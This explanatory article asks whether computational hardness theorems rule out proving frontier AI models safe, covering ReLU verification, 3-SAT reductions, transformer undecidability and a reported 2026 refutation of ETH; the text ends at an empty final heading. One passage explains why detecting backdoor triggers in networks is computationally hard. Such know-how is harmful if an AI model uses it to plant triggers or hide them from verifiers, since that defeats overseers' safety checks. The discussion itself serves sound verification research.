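# Do computational hardness results rule out proving frontier AI models safe?

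## What would a proof that an AI model is safe consist of?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have used it on hardware and software since the 1980s. In recent years several researchers have proposed that nobody should run a powerful AI system without a formal proof that it is safe. Others reply that theorems about computation make this difficult. Nobody knows a fast general method for checking that a neural network meets a requirement on every possible input. Some authors conclude that nobody will ever prove the safety of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today's frontier models have many billions of parameters.

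### Safety as a claim about every input

Once training has ended, a model's parameters no longer change, and the model is a function f: an input x goes in and an output f(x) comes out. (Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but the random numbers can count as part of the input.) A safety claim about f needs a set X of inputs that it covers. It also needs a specification S, a precise statement of what the model must or must not do, which is either true or false of any given input and output. The claim then reads:

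for every x in X, S(x, f(x)) is true.

A claim of this form is a universal property of the model, and a single exception makes it false.

Some universal properties are narrow. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small neural networks replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right", and the system picks the one with the lowest score. One requirement, for an intruder dead ahead and closing, can be stated without any terms that call for judgement. X contains every input in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, on a nearly opposite heading and flying at 960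 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself flies at 980 feet per second or more. S is the condition that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

A broad example is a chatbot that must never give dangerous help, say to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Here X is the set of all prompts the model accepts, and S would have to classify every possible reply to every possible prompt as dangerous help or not. Nobody has written such an S, and whether anybody could is a separate dispute. We will assume for now that one exists.

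Checking the claim by trying every prompt is impractical. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a method that sees only inputs and outputs, and must never pass a faulty model, needs in the worst case a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs, because any input it skips may be the one on which the model fails.

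Testing can't cover every input to the aircraft controller either, because its inputs vary continuously and are therefore infinite in number. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points.

A proof has to cover all the inputs at once, which requires looking inside the network. The ACAS Xu networks are made of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Across a region of inputs that all produce the same pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, a fast and standard technique, can then determine whether any point in the region violates the specification, however many points the region contains. If this check finds no violation for any pattern, the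 network has been proved to meet the specification.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm considers the two states of a unit separately only when it has to, and it discards combinations that cannot occur. The head-on requirement applied to 42 of the 45 networks, and Reluplex proved that it held for all 42. The proofs took a total of 52,080 case splits and just under eight hours of computing.

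### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a procedure that takes a model and a specification and outputs whether the model satisfies the specification. It is sound if it never certifies a model that violates the specification, and complete if it certifies every model that satisfies it. Neither property is very useful alone, because a verifier that rejects every model is sound and one that certifies every model is complete.

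Katz and colleagues proved their method both sound and complete, but their implementation fell somewhat short of this. One requirement, that a network should never output a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, covered almost the full range of inputs, and the program ran out of time without an answer. The program also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and the researchers acknowledge that it could not guarantee soundness because of rounding errors. On another requirement, the program found an input for which the network gave an advisory that the specification did not allow.

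That input is a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets someone else check a claim faster than they could work it out from scratch. Anyone who doubts that the model can fail can run it on that input and look at the output. Safety has no equally obvious short certificate, because a good output on one input doesn't show that the model is safe on the others, and a list of good outputs for every input would have as many entries as X has members.

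A formal proof can serve as a certificate of safety if it is short enough. It is a string of symbols that a simple program can check line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. It makes no difference who wrote the proof, so people could accept one from an AI system they do not trust. If X is finite and the claim is true, a proof exists, since going through the inputs one at a time is a proof, but for the chatbot that proof would have at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ lines.

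### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists study whether short certificates exist and how hard they are to find. They classify yes/no questions by how the work of answering them grows with their length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which complexity theorists count as fast. Polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

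The standard example of a question with no known fast method is satisfiability. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a formula that, with the variables renamed, looks like this:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The problem is to decide whether each letter can be set to true or false so that all three brackets come out true. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT when each bracket holds three entries, as here. Setting B and C to true and the other two letters to false works. Four letters allow only sixteen settings, ten of which work, but 300 letters allow 2³⁰⁰, as many as the on/off patterns of an ACAS Xu network.

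NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. 3-SAT is in NP because a setting that makes the formula true is a certificate, and checking it takes one reading of the formula. coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. "Is this formula false under every setting?" is in coNP, because one setting that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no. No one has found certificates for "yes" answers to that question that are always short. It is not known whether P equals NP or whether NP equals coNP.

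A question is NP-hard if a fast method for answering it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. An NP-hard question that is in NP, such as 3-SAT, is called NP-complete. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for the class coNP.

Sälzer and Lange define the corresponding question for neural networks. Given a network, a list of linear inequalities that describes the permitted inputs, and another list that describes a set of outputs, does any permitted input lead to an output in that set? If those outputs are the forbidden ones, "yes" means that the network can fail. This question is in NP, and the complementary question, whether the network is safe on every permitted input, is in coNP.

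An input to the network is a list of real numbers, so using a bad input as the certificate would require a further argument that one with a short written form exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which units are on and off, which takes one bit per unit. Linear programming then recovers a bad input from the pattern. The hardness theorems also show that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP.

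All of these are statements about the worst case. Worst-case hardness means that no fast algorithm is right on every instance (for NP-hard problems, assuming P and NP differ), but many instances may still be easy. For example, 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet Tegmark and Omohundro note that by 2000 engineers were routinely checking chip designs with programs that solve satisfiability problems.

### The proposal to build provably safe AI

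Tegmark and Omohundro argue that, because a computer has finitely many states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI system may well find that way, and will use it if the system is malicious or in malicious hands. They think tests and evaluations don't help enough, because an adversary can fake evidence of safety, which it can't do with a valid proof.

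Their remedy builds on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. People, with AI assistance, would write the specifications. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, and secure hardware would run only programs whose proofs passed the check. The specifications they have in mind range from modest ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, to far-reaching ones, such as that an AI never lies or never invents a bioweapon.

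They generally expect the programs that carry these proofs to be conventional code rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. A network would do the learning, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code with a proof attached. If that worked, nobody would need to prove a theorem about billions of trained weights, and the difficulty of verifying neural networks would affect the plan only indirectly.

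In May 2024 David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, among them Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a broader research programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification, also mathematical, describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

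Here S applies to consequences, whereas in the chatbot example it applied to text. For every x in X, the effects that the world model predicts from f(x) must be acceptable. The guarantee can also be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. Either way, it holds only as far as the world model is accurate, and critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough one for the harms that matter most.

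Supporters of provable safety hold that checking a proof takes little computation and that AI will soon make finding one take little too, however large the search space. Their opponents hold that the obstacle is mathematical and that better tools will not remove it. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying the safety of an AI system is coNP-complete, so checking a powerful system could take longer than the age of the universe. Meanwhile, the error rate that society can tolerate shrinks towards zero as systems become capable of more damage. Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that formal certification over open-ended inputs is impossible under standard assumptions. The problem is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program, which means that no algorithm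 answers it correctly in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states as a theorem that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relies on Agarwal's result but concludes only that worst-case theorems make a general procedure for open-ended deployment less likely, not that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

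## What do the hardness theorems say?

Computer scientists usually prove a problem hard by reduction. They take a problem already known to be hard and give a fast procedure that turns any instance of it into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. For neural networks, the old problem is often 3-SAT. The procedure turns a logical formula into a network and a specification, such that the network can violate the specification exactly when some assignment of true or false to the variables makes the formula true.

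### The first theorem and its repair

Katz and colleagues claimed in their 2017 paper on Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each half of the proof. The half showing that the problem is in NP used a bad input as the certificate without bounding its length. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap by using the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate instead.

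The other half, the reduction from 3-SAT, has to deal with a mismatch. A letter in a formula is either true or false, while an input to a network can be any real number. Katz and colleagues attached a small sub-network to each input to screen out values that were not close to 0 or 1. It computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for some small ε, and an input passed if the result lay between 0 and ε. But with ε = 0.1, the input x = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced the screen with

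ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile published a repair of their own for this half.

With both halves repaired, the problem is NP-complete as claimed. Sälzer and Lange then showed that it stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for specifications that only set bounds on individual inputs and on the output. In a separate theorem, they showed that it also stays NP-hard if every weight and bias takes one of three values: some negative number, zero and some positive number. The networks in that second proof have eight layers, so neither theorem covers networks that meet both restrictions.

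The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, because the number of on/off patterns is then also limited. Twenty units allow about a million patterns, and each can be checked with one linear program.

### Finding a failure and proving there is none

Deciding whether the network can fail on some permitted input is NP-complete, while deciding whether it is safe on every permitted input is coNP-complete. Authors often blur this distinction. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls the verification of ReLU networks NP-complete and, a few lines later, calls the verification of a safety requirement coNP-complete.

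An algorithm that decides whether a network can fail also decides whether it is safe, so the two questions take the same time to answer. But they differ in their certificates. Every network that can fail has a short certificate showing that it can. If every safe network had a short certificate of its safety, then every formula that is false under all settings of its variables would have one too, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

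### A formula turned into a network

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a reduction short enough to follow by hand. The paper's main result, on networks with noise in their weights, builds on this reduction. The reduction's network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter of the formula, and one hidden layer with four ReLU units for each of the formula's brackets, which are usually called clauses.

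Logicians call an entry in a clause, such as B or "not C", a literal. If the input for the letter A is a, then the literal A has the value a and the literal "not A" has the value 1 − a. A value of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause (not A or B or not C) becomes these four units:

- ReLU(1/2 − a), ReLU(b − 1/2) and ReLU(1/2 − c), each with output weight 2/3;
- ReLU((1 − a + b − c)/3), with output weight −1.

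The first three units are literal units, which output 1/2 if their literal is true and 0 if it is false, so each true literal adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to the network's output. The fourth, the overflow unit, subtracts 1/3 from the average of the three literal values, which gives 0 when one literal is true and 1/3 more for each additional true literal. Its negative output weight cancels this surplus.

| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Clause contributes |
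|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A satisfied clause therefore contributes exactly 1/3 and a false one contributes 0. The network's output is the sum over all clauses.

That settles the matter for inputs of 0 and 1, but the network also accepts everything in between, and the reduction would fail if some in-between input scored higher than every true/false setting. None does. Let L be the average of a clause's three literal values, and let D be the sum of their distances from the nearest whole number. A little algebra shows that the clause contributes

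min(L, 1/3) − D/3,

which is never more than 1/3. Now round every input to the nearest whole number. If the clause comes out false, all three of its literal values were at most one half before rounding, so each value equalled its own distance from zero. Then L = D/3, and the clause contributed zero or less. So rounding never lowers the contribution of any clause. (Leaving every input at 1/2, as a way of not committing to either answer, gives −1/6 per clause.)

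It follows that the network's largest possible output is

(m − u)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any setting of the letters leaves false. If the formula is satisfiable, u is 0 and the maximum is m/3. If it is not, the maximum is at most (m − 1)/3. Soltanalian also checked the identity numerically on 18 random formulas, whose networks had between 72 and 188 ReLU units, and it held to within rounding error.

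A small example uses three letters and eight clauses, one for each pattern of signs from (A or B or C) to (not A or not B or not C). Whatever values the letters get, exactly one clause is false, the one that contradicts those values at every position. So u = 1 and the network's maximum is 7/3. If (A or B or C) is replaced with a second copy of one of the other clauses, setting all three letters to false satisfies every clause, and the maximum rises to 8/3.

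The first network satisfies the specification "the output is at most 5/2" on every input in the cube, but the second does not. Both have 32 ReLU units and nearly the same weights. To certify the first and reject the second, a verifier must in effect determine that the first formula is unsatisfiable and the second is satisfiable. With three letters, it can do this by trying all eight assignments of true and false. For a formula with m clauses, the corresponding specification is "the output is at most m/3 − 1/6". A sound and complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

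### Approximate answers, few inputs, few layers

Verification can be NP-hard even when the verifier is allowed wrong answers in close cases, where the true maximum is just above or just below the limit. A theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001 shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that are fully satisfiable from formulas in which no setting satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. In Soltanalian's network, the first kind of formula gives a maximum of m/3 and the second kind a maximum of at most 3m/10. With m = 1,000 clauses, these values are about 333 and 300, and the problem remains NP-hard even if the verifier may give any answer when the maximum falls between them.

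*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The reason is clear from a related problem in the paper, whether a network ever gives a positive output. An estimate that may be off by a factor of a million must still be zero when the true maximum is zero and positive when it is positive, so it answers this yes/no question exactly.

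They also examine networks with few inputs. Some of these are easy to verify, and the method is enumeration. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a flat boundary, a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. If the layer has n units and the network has d inputs, the boundaries cut the input space into at most about n^d regions. The next hidden layer can cut each of these into about n^d pieces again. Froese and colleagues write ℓ for the number of layers including the output layer, so there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. One linear program per region and constraint finishes the job. The total running time is

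n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N),

where N is the number of bits needed to write the network down and poly(N) stands for some fixed power of N.

For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the bound is about a million regions, which a modern computer can easily go through. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers averaging 50 units each, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns we get by treating all 300 units as independent, but still far too many to go through.

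The formula is a problem because d is in the exponent of n. A better algorithm might have a running time that grows explosively only with d, such as 2^d · N³. Doubling the size of the network would then multiply the time by eight, however many inputs there were. Problems that have such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Complexity theorists believe that a problem has no such algorithm if it is hard for any class in the ascending series W[1], W[2] and so on. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ℓ-layer ReLU network ever gives a positive output is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to d, for every ℓ from 2 upwards. So the obstacle appears with a single hidden layer, and each further layer makes the problem hard for the next class in the series.

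The reduction for a single hidden layer starts from the problem of finding k connected nodes in a graph whose nodes come in k colours. The k nodes must include one of each colour, and every two of them must share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input selects a node of its colour by taking the whole number assigned to that node. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a single possible edge, and the network can add to its output if the graph contains that edge. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they don't.

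Limiting d alone is not enough either. With a single input and an unlimited number of layers, deciding whether the output is ever positive is still NP-hard. Only when both the number of inputs and the number of layers have fixed limits does enumeration run in polynomial time. (Froese and colleagues also concluded that enumeration is essentially the fastest method possible, but that conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT that was still open when they wrote in September 2026 and that an AI system at OpenAI refuted the following month.)

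None of this helps much with language models, which have both many inputs and many layers.

### Questions that are harder still

The theorems so far concern whether every input to one fixed network leads to an acceptable output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several other questions that someone certifying a network might ask. Some are no harder than this basic safety question, including non-interference and monotonicity, which are also coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Non-interference requires that the output never depend on a secret part of the input. Monotonicity requires, for instance, that a credit-risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. A tool that can decide whether two networks compute the same function can also decide non-interference, once someone translates the problem into a comparison of two copies of the network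 that receive the same public inputs but different secrets.

Backdoors are harder to rule out. A network has a backdoor if some trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, forces it to give an attacker's chosen answer whatever the rest of the input contains. Deciding whether such a trigger exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking that a given trigger works for every input is coNP-complete, so the trigger is not a certificate that anyone can check quickly. Wurm concludes that a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary robustness verifier would not settle whether a backdoor exists, unless the hierarchy collapses. The proof applies to triggers whose entries come from a finite list of values. Whether triggers made of arbitrary real numbers are equally hard to detect is an open question.

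The specification can also make verification harder. Sirri (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, considers a network trained to solve 3-SAT and requires only that it never accept an unsatisfiable formula. It may wrongly reject any number of satisfiable ones. Verifying even this is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the complementary class to the backdoor class. Every formula the network accepts must have a satisfying assignment, and finding one is itself NP-hard. The same kind of difficulty would arise for any model whose individual answers are hard to check.

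One of Wurm's theorems concerns networks whose weights are uncertain. Memory faults, radiation and analog chips can all alter a network's weights slightly after training, so it may matter whether any alteration within given tolerances can make the network fail. If the weights are known and the units just pass on their weighted input, the network is linear and verification is easy. If the weights can vary, the constraints contain products of unknowns, because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown signal from the previous layer. The problem is then ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains NP and is thought to be larger. The result holds even without ReLU units, and even for tolerances that shrink as the network grows.

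### Transformers and inputs of any length

Frontier language models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens. At each position in the sequence, a transformer gathers information from other positions, a step called attention. In the usual form, softmax attention, each position receives a weighted average of information from all the positions it can access. Theorists often study a simpler form, unique hard attention, in which each position copies information from only the highest-scoring position.

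*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers of this simpler kind that read a text and either accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts at least one text, of any length. If "accept" stands for "behave unsafely", this is the safety question again. The paper proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory exponential in the length of the problem's description. EXPSPACE-complete problems have been proven to have no fast algorithm, whereas for NP-hard problems this is a widely held conjecture.

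The proof relies on a small transformer being able to check a very long count. Its input is a text made of four-bit blocks, such as 0000, 0001 and 0010, with a separator and some other symbols between them. At each separator, the transformer attends to the previous separator and checks that the latest block is one more than the block before. It accepts the text only if the count starts at 0000, ends at 1111 and never skips a number. The shortest text it accepts therefore has 16 blocks, or 2^N blocks if each block has N bits.

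Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack such counts as the rows of a table. Each position also attends to the last place where the same counter value appeared, which is the cell directly above it. This lets the transformer check a complete log of a computer with 2^N memory cells. Such a computer can count to 2^(2^N) before it stops, so the shortest text that the transformer accepts can be at least that long. For N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

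It is uncertain how far this applies to real models. The theorem holds for fixed-precision numbers, which real hardware uses, but Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding analysis of softmax attention to future work. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that such results are sensitive to modelling choices, such as the type of attention, the numerical precision and how the model represents positions. Nothing suggests, either, that training produces transformers with enormous counters inside. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode such counters and so might be easier to verify.

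Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) show in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that the problem becomes undecidable for a class of transformers that read text of any length and calculate with exact numbers. It remains undecidable if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. No sound and complete verifier for this class can therefore exist, even with unlimited running time. Verifiers that sometimes reject a safe model remain possible.

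The same conclusion follows more directly for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. If there is no limit on how much such a model can write, it can use its own text as a scratchpad and run any program, which is what "Turing-complete" means. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves a version of this for the type of attention that language models use.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to such systems. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For safety, the argument starts with any program P and constructs a second program that runs P and then, if P stops, prints a forbidden message. The second program is safe exactly when P runs forever. A verifier that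 was always right about safety could therefore be used to determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Agarwal's claim that alignment is undecidable for architectures that can run any program is of this kind.

### Why a deployed model is a finite problem

The undecidability proofs require unlimited space, either for ever longer texts or for ever more precise numbers, and no deployed model has it. A real model stores each number in a fixed number of bits. It also has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including those it has written.

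Fixed precision by itself makes the problem decidable. Sälzer and colleagues show that a transformer computing with fixed-width numbers can distinguish only finitely many positions, so its treatment of positions must eventually repeat, and a search can stop at some point. That point may still be very far off. For these transformers the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, where NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long.

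Rounding doesn't make ordinary ReLU networks easier to verify either. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verification stays NP-complete when the network's weights and calculations use a fixed finite-width arithmetic. An earlier result had suggested that rounding raises the problem's complexity to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Alsmann and colleagues trace that increase to the specifications, which could refer to individual bits of a number and so express much more than linear inequalities can.

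The context window narrows the problem further by limiting the length of prompts. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a simple example of how precision limits length. A transformer that uses r bits to encode positions can handle at most 2^r tokens, which is about a million for 20 bits. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a computer could in principle run the model on each one and check the results. Rice's theorem does not apply to a finite list of prompts. An agent that saves notes to a disk can go beyond its context window, but the disk is also finite.

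Sälzer and colleagues worked out how hard the problem is for their expressive class of transformers when texts have a maximum length. Theorists measure running time against the length of the question as written, and a limit of 1,000,000 tokens takes only seven digits to write. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete by that measure, but NP-complete when running time is measured against the million tokens themselves, which is more natural for someone who has to run the model. The certificate of a failure is the prompt that causes it, which can be checked by running the model once.

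So if a computer can evaluate the specification S quickly, the problem of deciding whether a chatbot with a fixed context window is safe on every prompt is in coNP, the same class as the aircraft controller problem. It can be solved in principle because the number of possible prompts is finite, but with the vocabulary assumed earlier, a window of a million tokens allows more than 10^5,000,000 of them.

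## What do the theorems assume, and what changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell?

The NP-hardness theorems show only that a fast verifier would yield a fast method for 3-SAT. Ruling out a fast verifier also requires assuming that 3-SAT has no fast method, which nobody has proved, and a proof seems a long way off. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that nobody has even shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose number of logic gates grows faster than in proportion to the input. The EXPSPACE and undecidability results for transformers need no such assumption, but they concern texts of unlimited length.

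### Five assumptions

The weakest assumption the theorems use is that P and NP differ. The assumption that NP and coNP differ is stronger, because if P equalled NP, coNP would equal both.

Three more assumptions form a chain in which each follows from the next. The first is FPT ≠ W[1]. FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, which can be solved in time F(k) · N^c for a parameter k, a problem length N and a constant c. FPT ≠ W[1] is the conjecture that this class does not contain the problem of finding a k-clique, a set of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. The second is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. ETH is consistent with an algorithm that takes 1.3^n steps but rules out one that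 takes 2^√n. The third, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), states that as the permitted clause length grows, the best possible running time approaches 2^n, the time it takes to try every assignment.

SETH implies ETH, ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], and FPT ≠ W[1] implies P ≠ NP. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum examined the second implication in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*.

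| Assumption | Consequence for verifying ReLU networks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No sound and complete verifier always runs in polynomial time | Open |
| NP ≠ coNP | Some safe networks have no short certificate of safety | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | No verifier runs in time F(d) · N^c on networks with d inputs | Open |
| ETH | Enumerating the network's linear regions is essentially the fastest method | Refuted |
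| SETH | With d inputs, the worst-case time grows almost as fast as 2^d or faster | Refuted |

### The refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT that one of its models had found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For any fixed clause length, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

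(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c. That refutes ETH, and SETH with it. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at n = 65,536 and does not fall to one half until n = 2^256, a number with 78 digits. (The bound also hides a constant factor in the exponent.)

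OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The bound in that version is slightly weaker but still refutes ETH. Anthropic had its own refutation, which also exists in Lean. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

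### Which verification results lost their support

The NP-hardness and coNP-hardness theorems still hold now that ETH is false, as do the W-hardness theorems for networks with few inputs, because they only compare problems with each other. But the W-hardness theorems rule out fixed-parameter tractable algorithms only if FPT ≠ W[1], and it is less clear that this assumption is still reasonable.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains how ETH is related to the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. A class called M[1] lies between FPT and W[1], and one version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1]. The new algorithms refute that version too, so FPT and M[1] are the same class. Researchers had wondered whether M[1] and W[1] might also be the same. A proof of this would now refute FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has found one, so W[1] may still be larger than FPT.

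A fast algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a fast algorithm for finding cliques. Suppose we want to find a clique of 10 nodes, all connected to each other, among 1,000. Ten bits are enough to name a node, so 100 variables can describe any choice of ten. Clauses rule out every choice that includes two unconnected nodes. But each clause has 20 literals, and splitting it into clauses of three, as 3-SAT requires, adds 17 new variables. If half of all pairs of nodes are unconnected, the formula has hundreds of millions of variables instead of 100.

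Froese and colleagues' conclusion that enumeration is essentially optimal did lose its support. Their reduction turns the search for a k-clique into a verification question about a network with k inputs. ETH implied that the exponent of the running time for k-clique must grow in proportion to k, so the exponent for verification had to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. They derived a similar bound for networks with few inputs and many layers. Both arguments assume ETH, which is false, but their conclusions may still be correct. Fortnow makes this point about the consequences of ETH and SETH in general.

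Other hypotheses can take ETH's place. Stefan Szeider proposed one about graphs whose nodes form a grid of k rows and k columns. The problem is to find a clique with one node from each row. Trying all k^k choices takes time 2^O(k log k), and the hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve the problem in time 2^o(k log k). Molter reports that assuming this hypothesis restores the old bound for k-clique, and with it the bound of Froese and colleagues. But the hypothesis is only weeks old, and Szeider chose it because the new algorithms are not known to break it.

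An older candidate is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990. For formulas of length L, it rules out a running time of 2^(L^c) for any fixed c below 1, but allows 2^(L/log L). The new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under SH, with slightly smaller exponents. Their theorem covers any fast reduction from 3-SAT that increases the problem's size by at most a constant factor. Soltanalian's reduction qualifies because its network has one input per variable and four ReLU units per clause. So if SH is true, no sound and complete verifier runs in time 2^(s^0.99) on networks with s inputs and units in total.

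The bound from SETH also has a substitute. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms leave open whether solving formulas with n variables and clauses of unlimited length takes close to 2^n steps. A ReLU unit can add up any number of literals, so these formulas also translate into networks with one input per variable. If solving the formulas takes close to 2^n steps, verifying networks with d inputs takes close to 2^d.

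Some bounds based on ETH have turned out to be false, though. Cluster Editing is the problem of adding or deleting at most k edges to split a graph into separate groups whose members are all connected to each other. Researchers had ruled out a running time of 2^o(k) · n^O(1) by assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives an algorithm with that running time. The result required a new argument connecting Cluster Editing to 3-SAT and did not follow directly from the refutation of ETH.

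### Why verification got no faster

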